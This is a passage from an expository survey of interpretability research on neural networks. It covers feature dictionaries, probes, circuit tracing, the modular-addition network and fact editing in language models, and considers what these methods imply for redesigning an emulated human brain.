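The penalty on active features can produce a wrong dictionary even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a network has two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word "short". Both are present on the word "short", so a dictionary with exactly these two features has a penalty of 2*λ* on that word. Another dictionary could keep the first feature but replace the second with the sum of the two directions. It then uses only one feature on "short", of length √2, and has a penalty of 1.41*λ*. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, but training favors the second because its penalty is lower, even though its "starts with S" feature is inactive on a word that starts with S.

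Researchers call this absorption, and they have found this example in a version of Gemma 2. Deleting the "starts with S" feature would leave the property in place wherever a more specific feature had absorbed it.

Training can also favor splitting one feature into many. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers generated artificial data from two clusters, and a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features got a better loss than the best dictionary of two features. Finding many fine-grained features therefore doesn't prove that the network has them.

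Separate training runs also produce different features. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train an autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starts, often fewer than half of the features appear both times. Common and easily described features tend to recur, as the Arabic one did, while rare ones vary widely.

### Probes and random baselines

Probes are an older and simpler tool. An analyst collects inputs that have some property and inputs that lack it, then fits a single direction *v* and a constant *c* so that *v* · *h* + *c* is high when the property is present, where *h* is the network's activation vector. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that these probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and the team made research on autoencoders a lower priority.

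Other comparisons had similar results. In one described by Shi and colleagues, researchers tried to favour the autoencoders by making the labelled data scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, or by testing on a different kind of text. Ordinary probes still performed better on average in every condition, though the autoencoders' dictionaries did better on some datasets. In another comparison, dictionaries weren't competitive with simpler methods at either detecting concepts or steering the model's output.

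The usual reply is that a probe finds only what the analyst has already named, whereas a dictionary can find features that nobody thought to look for. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and similar methods for known concepts, and dictionaries for exploration. This seems right, and it matters for redesign because nobody could label in advance the form in which a brain stores a telephone number.

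One weakness of probes is that they can detect a property the network doesn't use. On an untrained network given chess games as text, probes scored 0.89 out of 1 at predicting whether a player could still castle, because that depends heavily on how many moves have passed.

A similar problem undermined the evidence for dictionaries. In 2025 researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random, and the resulting features also scored as "interpretable". These models had learned nothing, so the structure presumably came from the text, because similar words produce similar activations even under random weights. In a 2026 experiment, researchers froze the feature directions or other parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained only the rest. The features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary.

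These results cast more doubt on the interpretability score than on dictionaries themselves, because dictionaries can outperform random baselines on stricter tests. For networks that play chess, where analysts know the true position on the board, dictionaries from a trained network recover far more of the position than dictionaries from a random one. On a language task whose internal steps researchers had already traced, trained dictionaries gave much better control of the answer than dictionaries with frozen random directions. But for large models, analysts rarely have a known answer to test against.

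### Where the methods stand in late 2026

Most successors to the original autoencoder fix a specific flaw. One kind keeps only the *k* strongest features for each input instead of penalising strength, which avoids underestimating how strong those features are. "Matryoshka" autoencoders, named after the nested Russian dolls, must also reconstruct the activations using only the first part of the dictionary. The general features in that part therefore have to work without the specialised ones, which cut the absorption rate on the first-letter test from 0.49 to 0.05.

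Another kind focuses on the network's output instead of its activations. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 features for one direction that varied a lot but hardly affected what the model wrote after the first word of a text. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output as well used two. Transcoders go further and imitate what a layer does to its input, which makes it easier to trace how one feature leads to another. A smaller line of work splits up the network's weights, but so far only in fairly small demonstrations.

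Variance is a poor guide to importance. In a 2026 experiment, researchers identified directions that affect which words a model is disposed to produce. These directions accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in a typical concept's activations. Yet when the researchers asked the model for an example of a category and swapped this small part for that of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped all the rest. The third of the variance missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's reconstruction could therefore matter very little or a great deal.

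Some features may not be single directions. Language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles, and one model represents its count of the characters in a line as a position along a curve. A dictionary of single directions can only represent a curve by splitting it into many small pieces, and an analyst who examined the pieces one by one could easily miss the curve.

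Researchers also lack a reliable way to score a dictionary. On one measure in a widely used benchmark, a test dictionary made of true features with exactly the right strengths ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones. Barez and colleagues advise treating any dictionary as one workable approximation among several. Researchers can now find millions of directions in a large model, many of which are easy to describe and some of which can change its behaviour as expected, but they can't yet show that any such set is complete or that it is the one the network uses.

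### Mixed responses in neurons

Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, many neurons respond to mixtures of variables, such as which picture a monkey is looking at and which task it is performing. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list this "mixed selectivity" alongside polysemantic units as a concern shared by both fields. They think the activity of single neurons is often not enough to explain how a brain computes.

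The two phenomena may have different causes, however. Superposition mixes unrelated features to save space, and an analyst would like to separate them. In a brain, mixing can be part of the computation. Suppose a monkey must press left for picture A in task 1 and for picture B in task 2, and right otherwise. No weighted sum of a pure "picture" cell and a pure "task" cell can identify when to press left. Adding a third cell that fires only for picture A in task 1 makes this possible. A dictionary that described the third cell as a sum of "picture" and "task" features would lose its specific response to the combination, which the weighted sum needs.

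The idea of a sparse dictionary came partly from neuroscience. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field fitted one to photographs of natural scenes, and its elements closely resembled the small, tilted edges that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. That is good evidence that sparse codes are relevant to brains, but the dictionary described the photographs, not recorded brain activity. To analyse recordings, neuroscientists have more often used methods that summarise many cells with a few signals, like the one Jonas and Kording applied to the 6502 chip. Sparse autoencoders instead assume that there are more features than neurons.

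Sparse autoencoders also need a lot of data. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion samples for 512 units. If brain states had to be a tenth of a second apart to count as separate samples, collecting that many from one brain would take about 25 years. Most recordings also miss most of the cells. Many copies of an emulation running at once could supply the samples much faster.

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin took 16,384 transcoder features per layer from two small Gemma 3 models and linked features that tend to be active together. The resulting networks share four well-known properties of cortical networks, including tightly knit communities and a few highly connected hubs. This resemblance is in the overall structure of the networks, so it doesn't show that a brain has units like these features.

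### Choosing units for a brain

Bricken and colleagues consider a set of features useful if people can describe what activates each feature and how it affects later parts of the network, and if the features together account for much of what a layer does. The same conditions would work for a brain, though the results differ from one region to another.

Single cells are good units in the worm and in parts of the fly, where biologists can find the same neuron in every animal and silencing it often has a specific effect. In mammals, losing one neuron usually has no noticeable effect, so a cell-by-cell description would be very long and explain little.

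Cell types give a much shorter description of a brain, and drugs and genetic tools can act on them. But one type can take part in many circuits, so changing it everywhere is closer to tuning the brain than to redesigning it.

**Population patterns**, meaning directions or curves in the joint activity of many cells, are the brain's closest match to the features of artificial networks. The fly's compass is the clearest case, because the position of its bump of activity represents the fly's heading, which no single cell does alone. Patterns may also transfer between individuals better than synapses do, if brains resemble the trained networks that Huang and colleagues compared.

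None of these covers the slow chemical signals and lasting changes inside cells that the small nervous systems also depend on, so a full set of units for a brain would probably have to combine several kinds. The results with random networks show that a pattern's readable name would be weak evidence that the brain uses it. Operators of an emulation could run a better test by predicting how removing a pattern would change a person's recall of a telephone number, removing it in a copy of the emulation, and checking whether recall changed as predicted and whether anything else changed.

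## Tracing how an artificial network computes an answer

A dictionary of features lists what a network represents, but it doesn't explain how the network gets from a question to an answer. To explain that, analysts look for circuits, which are sets of connected features or units that carry out one identifiable computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods into those that only observe a network and those that change it to see what happens. Observation alone explained little about the 6502 chip, and most of the good evidence about circuits comes from changing the network.

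Nearly all of this work concerns transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of its input, and each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and a block of ordinary units then processes each list separately. The network uses the last token's final list to compute a score for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

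### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate a part, an analyst runs the network on an input and records the score of the right answer. The analyst then reruns the input with the part's output replaced by something uninformative and measures how far the score falls. The replacement can be zeros, the part's average output over many inputs, or its output on another input chosen at random, which researchers call resampling. The choice matters because a part may never output zeros in normal use. Replacing its output with zeros would then give later parts an input they never received in training, which would cause some of the drop in score.

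Ablation shows that a part matters. Activation patching shows which information it carries, and it needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The analyst does three runs:

1. Run the Eiffel Tower sentence and save all the activations.
2. Run the Colosseum sentence and record the probability of "Paris", which is low.
3. Run the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrite one part's activations with the saved ones, and record the probability of "Paris" again.

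The usual measure is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

recovery = (patched − Colosseum) / (Eiffel − Colosseum)

If "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 in the first run, 0.02 in the second and 0.68 in the third, the recovery is 0.66 / 0.88, or 75 per cent. The analyst repeats the third run for every part of the network. Parts with high recovery carry the information that separates the two sentences. The method misses parts that do the same job for both sentences, such as registering that a place name should come next, so the result depends on which pair of sentences the analyst picked.

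Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) used such methods in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit they found uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

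### A network that adds on a circle

The most complete explanation of a trained network concerns a much simpler task, adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. To answer pairs it had not trained on, the network had to be using a general method.

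Nanda and colleagues noticed that the activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They used a Fourier transform, which splits any signal into simple waves, on the 128 numbers with which the network represents each input. Of 56 possible waves, only six had any noticeable strength, and later parts of the network used five of those. Each has a frequency

*w* = 2π*k* / 113, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52

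These waves suit the task because each one repeats every 113 steps. The numbers 150 and 37 therefore have the same cosine and the same sine, so the network never has to subtract 113.

For each frequency, the network first converts *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). Its attention heads and units then combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

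cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The cosines and sines of *wc* are fixed numbers stored in the weights, so this step only multiplies by constants and adds. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because *a* + *b* − *c* is then 0 or 113.

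One wave isn't enough to separate the candidates reliably. For 100 + 50, the wave with *k* = 14 gives the right answer, 37, a score of 1, but it also gives 45 a score of 0.998. The other four waves' scores for 45 vary widely. If all five waves count equally, 37 totals 5 and 45 totals 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account. If it is right, the weights that connect the units to the scores should contain only the cosine and sine of the five frequencies, and a version with just those ten components differs from the real weights by less than 0.55 per cent. When they replaced 433 of the 512 units with the formulas that best described them, the network's already tiny error rose by 3 per cent and its accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores noticeably worsened performance, and keeping only those five cut the error by 70 per cent. When they deleted the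 ten directions from the units' activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

The last few results are the most convincing, because the description predicted which changes would be harmful and which harmless. The description is also short, so it counts as the kind of understanding that redesign requires. It even showed that the wave method began to form after about 1,400 passes, which could not be seen from the network's answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped thousands of passes later, when the network lost its memorised answers.

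This took a lot of manual work on a tiny network, and it depended on someone recognising the waves. A similar network that learned to multiply modulo 113 seemed much harder to read, because analysts found all the frequencies mixed together. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had used the wrong kind of wave. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. When the analysis ordered the numbers by exponent, a few clean frequencies appeared, showing that the network multiplies by adding exponents. The analysts had all the data from the start, but they needed this piece of number theory to interpret them.

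### Rival explanations of the same task

Other networks that learn modular addition may not use this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some seemed to use what Zhong and colleagues called the Clock algorithm, adding angles as Nanda's network does. Others, whose attention heads could only average their inputs, used a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

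A Pizza network also places *a* and *b* on a circle, at the angles *wa* and *wb*, but then takes the midpoint between them. The direction of the midpoint from the centre depends on *a* + *b*, so the network can tell the answer from the "slice" in which the midpoint falls. Its scores are

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor in the Pizza formula is the Clock's score. The first factor shrinks to almost nothing when *a* and *b* lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing each network's representation of the numbers to a single circle. The Pizza network then failed completely for certain differences between *a* and *b*, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The Pizza formula also accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in the Pizza network's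 scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

Both networks answered every question correctly, so nobody could have told them apart by their answers. Many other networks fitted neither description. By a strict test, only about a third of the one-layer networks and a tenth of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the rest unexplained. This variety of mechanisms behind the same answers looks like the degeneracy of the lobster circuits.

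McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more general algorithm. Units that share a frequency respond to a limited set of candidate answers. Each frequency picks out a different set, and only the right answer belongs to all of them. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies a network needs to separate the right answer from the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained matched this result.

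In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks of both designs and found almost the same patterns in each. They also examined the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that the inputs to its units formed the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

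The four groups disagree about the middle of the computation. They all found waves at a few frequencies and scores that add the waves up, and Nanda and colleagues' ablations tested these same parts. A person could therefore predict quite safely what happens when a frequency is removed, but to alter the middle step, they would have to decide which account is right. Researchers have studied this one-layer network for almost three years with perfect access, and a similar disagreement about a mechanism in a brain would be far harder to settle.

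### Attribution graphs for a language model

Commercial language models are too big to analyze by hand. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) automated part of the work in *Circuit Tracing* and applied their method to a small 18-layer language model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model computed the next token.

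1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary of features that imitates the model's blocks of units. Each feature reads a token's list at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They swap these features in for the blocks of units, which gives them a "replacement model".
3. For the prompt they want to study, they add whatever corrections make each layer's output match the original exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token's list takes from the others.
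4. With all this fixed, one feature's influence on another is its activation multiplied by a single connection weight, and the influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input.
5. They remove features and connections that barely affect the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.
6. They label the remaining features, partly by hand, and group similar ones.
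7. They change a group of features in the original model and check whether the others respond as the graph implies.

The corrections in step 3 are necessary because the replacement model is only a rough copy. In the 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The prompts were moderately hard, since Ameisen and colleagues used only those that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. The corrections make the match perfect by construction, so the evidence that the graph shows the model's own mechanism comes from step 7, not from the match.

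One example is Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. The graph shows two parallel sets of paths. One handles the last digits. Its features that respond to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promote sums that end in 5. The other handles rough sizes and leads to features for a sum near 92. Together they single out 95. This method differs from both the carrying taught in school and the method of the networks that add on a circle.

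The features for pairs of last digits are there for a reason that a little algebra explains. A single feature receives one contribution from the first number and another from the second, so its inputs must satisfy

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

A detector for "the sum is 5" should fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If a feature in the first step did this, its total input would be positive for both problems. Its total inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same amount, so at least one of those would be positive too, and the feature would also fire for a sum that isn't 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which works like a small table of sums.

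Ameisen and colleagues then reversed the sign of the features for a first number ending in 6. The last-digit paths collapsed, the rough-size paths mostly survived, and the model confidently answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to. This gap is important for redesign because deliberately improving a mind requires predicting what a change will produce.

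The prompts that Anthropic described in detail are ones where the method worked. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular words. When the 18-layer model completed an invented name, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG", the word "National" hardly appeared in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affected where the heads attended, which the method holds fixed.

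A graph also covers only one prompt. To get a description that holds for all prompts, Ameisen and colleagues computed the connection weights between features directly. Many of the strongest links made no sense, because millions of features share the same lists of numbers and so have accidental connections, even if they are never active together. Weighting the links by how often features are active together removed many of these accidental links but also changed which of the real links looked important.

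Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Anyone can now trace an openly available model. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic claims only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

### Why the tests themselves can mislead

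All these methods rely on interventions, and networks can respond to interventions in confusing ways, such as self-repair. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers switched off one part of a language model and other parts changed their behaviour and took over its function. Wang, Variengien and colleagues saw this in GPT-2. When they disabled the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, backup heads that had contributed little began to do the copying. The network hadn't learned anything, because its weights hadn't changed, and the backup heads were reacting to a different input.

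Self-repair makes important parts look unimportant. Suppose a head normally adds 5 points to the score of the right answer, and a backup adds 4 points only when that head is ablated. Ablating the head then lowers the score by 1 point, so an analyst who looked only at the total would conclude that the head hardly matters. Ablating parts together helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

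Researchers have also found models in which many independent groups of components do the same thing. If two groups each produce the right answer, a circuit containing either one alone reproduces the model's behaviour and passes the test, but it explains only part of how the model computes the answer.

Analysts usually score a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit preserves the model's output when everything else is replaced. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this score picks the better of two circuits of equal size. For each pair, they computed the score on 100 prompts and measured how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on 100 others. In most tasks, they measured this by counting how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model.

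With resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs that came from four automatic search methods. Geng and colleagues also compared pairs of variants of a circuit that earlier researchers had identified for one task. In this task, a model has to complete a span of years with a later year than the first. The score ranked the worse variant higher in 4.4 per cent of pairs with resampling and in 53.4 per cent when zeros were the replacement, which is no better than chance. In the pairs that the score got wrong with zeros, the variant it ranked higher gave a later year about 26 percentage points less often than the other.

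Their explanation is that replacing everything outside a circuit puts the circuit in conditions it never meets in normal use, and some circuits happen to tolerate this better than others. When they restored some of the original signals, the ranking became correct in 96 of 100 cases they had selected. However, their own measure is not neutral, because it also relies on resampling. A circuit that is closer to the real mechanism but reacts badly to resampled signals would count as the worse one.

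It also relies on resampling, so a circuit that is closer to the real mechanism but reacts badly to resampled signals would be judged worse.

Replacement models have a related weakness, which is that their most active features can change when a sentence is reworded. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording, using sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of language models. Replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about 11 to 18 of the 20 features the same on average across layers, depending on the model (a Jaccard similarity of 0.37 to 0.79). When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 5 to 14 stayed the same (0.13 to 0.54). In their example, the main features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen switched to features about workplace culture.

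They also computed a guaranteed limit on how far a replacement can differ from the original layer over a whole region of similar inputs. In GPT-2 the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones, where they doubt that the features support any meaningful interpretation. Retraining an autoencoder to reduce the limit cut it by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive a rewording. Part of the instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, because an accurate dictionary of features has to reflect the model's own instability, and GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21 per cent of the single-synonym rewordings.

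### Networks trained to be readable

Developers can avoid some of these problems by training a network that is easier to read. Barez and colleagues list several ways to do this, including training with few active features, few attention links or few nonzero weights. In OpenAI's November 2025 paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections.

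They then removed every part that wasn't needed for a given task. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the remaining circuit, one unit detects quotation marks, another tells single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark. For tasks like this, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

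Gao and colleagues estimated that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the largest ordinary networks have around a trillion.

The builders of an emulation couldn't do this, because they don't train the network. They copy its connections from a scan, and those connections come from one person's genes and experience. Setting most of them to zero would damage or destroy the mind the emulation is meant to reproduce. The builders could train a separate, sparse network to imitate the person's behaviour, but it would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and its circuits might not match the person's.

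OpenAI's models were readable because each unit had few connections, whereas a neuron can have 10,000 synapses. The brain's wiring is sparse in the sense that such a neuron connects to at most about one in nine million of the brain's other neurons, a far smaller fraction than in OpenAI's models.

### Loops, noise and learning

A transformer processes its input in one pass from the first layer to the last, so an attribution graph has a beginning and an end. In a brain, signals travel in loops, with a cell affecting its neighbours and those neighbours affecting the same cell a few milliseconds later. An analyst can draw a graph without loops by including each cell once per time step, but a graph of one second of an emulated brain in millisecond steps would have 86 trillion nodes before pruning. An ablation would also be harder to interpret, since its effects would return to the part the analyst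 had altered.

The closest evidence from artificial networks comes from AI agents, which act, observe the result and act again. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a language model that used live websites. In about a third of its 2,071 actions, it tried to click on something that wasn't on the page. They searched for the parts of the model responsible and tried many combinations of interventions. The best combination corrected 8.9 per cent of the bad actions and spoiled 2.4 per cent of the good ones, so no small set of parts seemed to account for the failure.

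Activation patching needs two runs that differ in only one respect, and Aghzal and colleagues had difficulty making such pairs. They deleted the correct action from the list that the agent could choose from, but only 38 per cent of the deletions produced the intended error, and after a single step the two runs had drifted too far apart to compare. The information that the agent relied on also varied between steps. Scrambling the list of actions changed some decisions, but in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same item before and could recover it from its own history.

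An emulation's operators would have one advantage, because they could restore a saved state and start the runs with and without a change from exactly the same point. Noise would limit this advantage. Even if both runs use the same random numbers, the change will make a few cells fire at different times, and in a system as sensitive as a brain the runs will soon differ in ways that have little to do with the change. The operators would have to look at the first moments after the change or average over many runs with different random numbers. Detecting that a change raised a person's chance of recalling a word from 50 to 52 per cent, for example, would take about 10,000 runs with the change and 10,000 without it.

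Learning would keep changing an emulated brain's synapses during the experiment. An operator could switch off plasticity, but some synapses change within a fraction of a second as part of normal processing, so the emulation might then compute differently. If plasticity stayed on, the brain could use existing backup parts to compensate for the operator's change and also rewire itself around it over days or weeks, as happens when people recover from a stroke.

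## Changing a network on the basis of what was found

The ablations and patches described so far were temporary tests, whereas redesign requires changes that stay in place and have the intended effect.

### Reverse engineering as knowing what to change

Gurushankar and Grover (2021) formalized Lazebnik's repair test in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*. Their system is a network of nodes joined by one-way connections. At each time step, every node applies a function to the values that reach it and stores the result. An intervention changes the function that one node computes at one time step. The system's input-output relationship is the full list of inputs and their outputs.

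An analyst who claims to have reverse engineered the system must be able to change that relationship on request. The requests come from a collection *H* of goals. Each goal is a set of input-output relationships that would all be acceptable, such as every relationship in which an addictive drug no longer brings a reward. The analyst may read the whole system and then has to write a program. The system counts as (*H*, *L*, *M*, *Q*)-reverse engineered if the program meets these conditions:

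- It is at most *M* bits long.
- For any goal in *H*, it names the smallest set of interventions that achieves the goal, as long as *L* or fewer are enough.
- If *L* interventions are not enough, it answers "no solution".
- It tries out at most *Q* sets of interventions on the system before answering.

The limits *M* and *Q* rule out brute force. Without them, an analyst could store the effect of every possible intervention or search until something worked. A full simulation fails because it is too long. A short, true explanation can also fail, because an analyst may learn from it why a system behaves as it does but not how to make it behave differently.

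In one of Gurushankar and Grover's examples, a message travels along the diagonal of a square grid of nodes. To deliver the message to the node in row 7, column 4 instead, an analyst has to change the three nodes that link that position to the diagonal. The same rule works for a grid of any size, and a program that applies it only has to store two coordinates and a few instructions.

Their example from the brain is the reward network, where stimulation experiments have found a "hotspot" that strengthens the response to addictive stimuli and a "coldspot" that weakens it. Suppose the hotspot's signal is 10, and a surgeon wants two later regions to receive 8 each. If both regions receive the hotspot's signal minus the coldspot's, the surgeon only has to set the coldspot's signal to 2. But if one region receives the hotspot's signal divided by the coldspot's, that region needs a coldspot signal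 of 1.25 while the other still needs 2, so the surgeon has to intervene in two places. The surgeon can't tell which case applies just from knowing that one spot strengthens the response and the other weakens it, and neuroscientists mostly have this coarser kind of knowledge about the reward network.

Gurushankar and Grover also proved that no algorithm can do this for every system if the nodes can store infinitely many different values. The proof doesn't apply to an emulation on an ordinary computer, because its variables can take only finitely many values. The problem is then solvable in principle, and the practical obstacle is the amount of searching.

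The definition has two weaknesses as a standard for redesigning a mind. Gurushankar and Grover wanted the fewest interventions because each one in a brain may need surgery, and they saw no natural reason to seek the fewest in an artificial network. An emulation's operator would have no such reason either, and would care more about side effects than about the number of interventions. The definition also requires someone to list the acceptable input-output relationships, which is easy for a message on a grid but which nobody could do for a person.

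### Inserting one fact into a language model

Researchers have the most experience with a modest change, replacing one fact in a language model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model stores facts such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle". They scrambled the subject's name and restored the original activations one place at a time, a form of activation patching. Restoring the blocks of units in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name mattered most.

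Each block first turns a token's list into a set of unit values, *k*, and then multiplies them by a table of weights, *W*, to get the numbers it adds to the list, *v* = *Wk*. Meng and colleagues treated this as a lookup, with *k* as the key for the Space Needle and *v* as what the model recalls about it. To make the model say "Paris", they did the following:

1. They ran the model on 50 short random texts that ended in "Space Needle" and averaged the unit values to get the key, *k*\*.
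2. They used gradient descent to find a value, *v*\*, that would make "Paris" the likely answer while changing as little as possible of what the model says the Space Needle is.
3. They changed the weights so that the key retrieves the new value:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

The added table is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. *C* is computed from the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and it steers the change away from directions that the model uses often. Multiplying *W*′ by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output moves by the same correction, *v*\* − *Wk*\*, multiplied by

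(*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

A key with no overlap is unaffected, and a key whose ratio is 0.31 receives 31 per cent of the correction. If networks store features in superposition, many keys will overlap a little, so some spillover is hard to avoid.

In a test of 10,000 edits, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.8 per cent of the time, up from 22.2 per cent before editing. This looked like good evidence that Meng and colleagues had found where the model stores facts and could therefore change them.

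Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that inference on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. If the inference were right, an edit should work best in the layer where tracing locates the fact. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. Edits scored above 96 per cent in every layer they tested except the last.

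A likely reason is that all the layers add to the same lists of numbers, so a strong new value in one layer can override what the others contribute. The old fact may still be in the weights. Hase and colleagues tried four other versions of the editing problem, including erasing a fact, and found a clear relation between tracing results and editing success in only one. Even in that version, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

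An operator who only wants a particular output can get it without finding the original mechanism, so a successful edit is weak evidence of understanding. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) makes the same point about newer editing results, which may come from search rather than understanding.

### What happens to other facts

Changing one fact can change others. If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the league he plays in and the country he lives in change too, while his mother stays the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of 5,000 edits with questions about such consequences. The editing methods usually changed the fact itself but often failed to change what followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing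 the weights, got the best scores.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, found that the problem persists when they ran five editing methods on the same test with GPT-J. On average, 63 per cent of the related facts that should have changed did, but so did 65 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same. Such disturbance was most common where the model's keys for the facts to be preserved lay close together. Their own method plans the new values for related facts jointly and rejects edits that look risky, which improved both measures by at least 7 per cent.

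Some of the early success also came from lenient testing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that testers had usually fed the model the correct answer word by word as it wrote, so one mistake couldn't lead to another, and had cut off its output at the length of the right answer. When the models could answer freely, average success on the paper's set of real questions fell from about 96 per cent to 38.5 per cent. Two of the newest methods did worst, because the edited models tended to give the right answer and then add wrong information.

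### Thousands of edits

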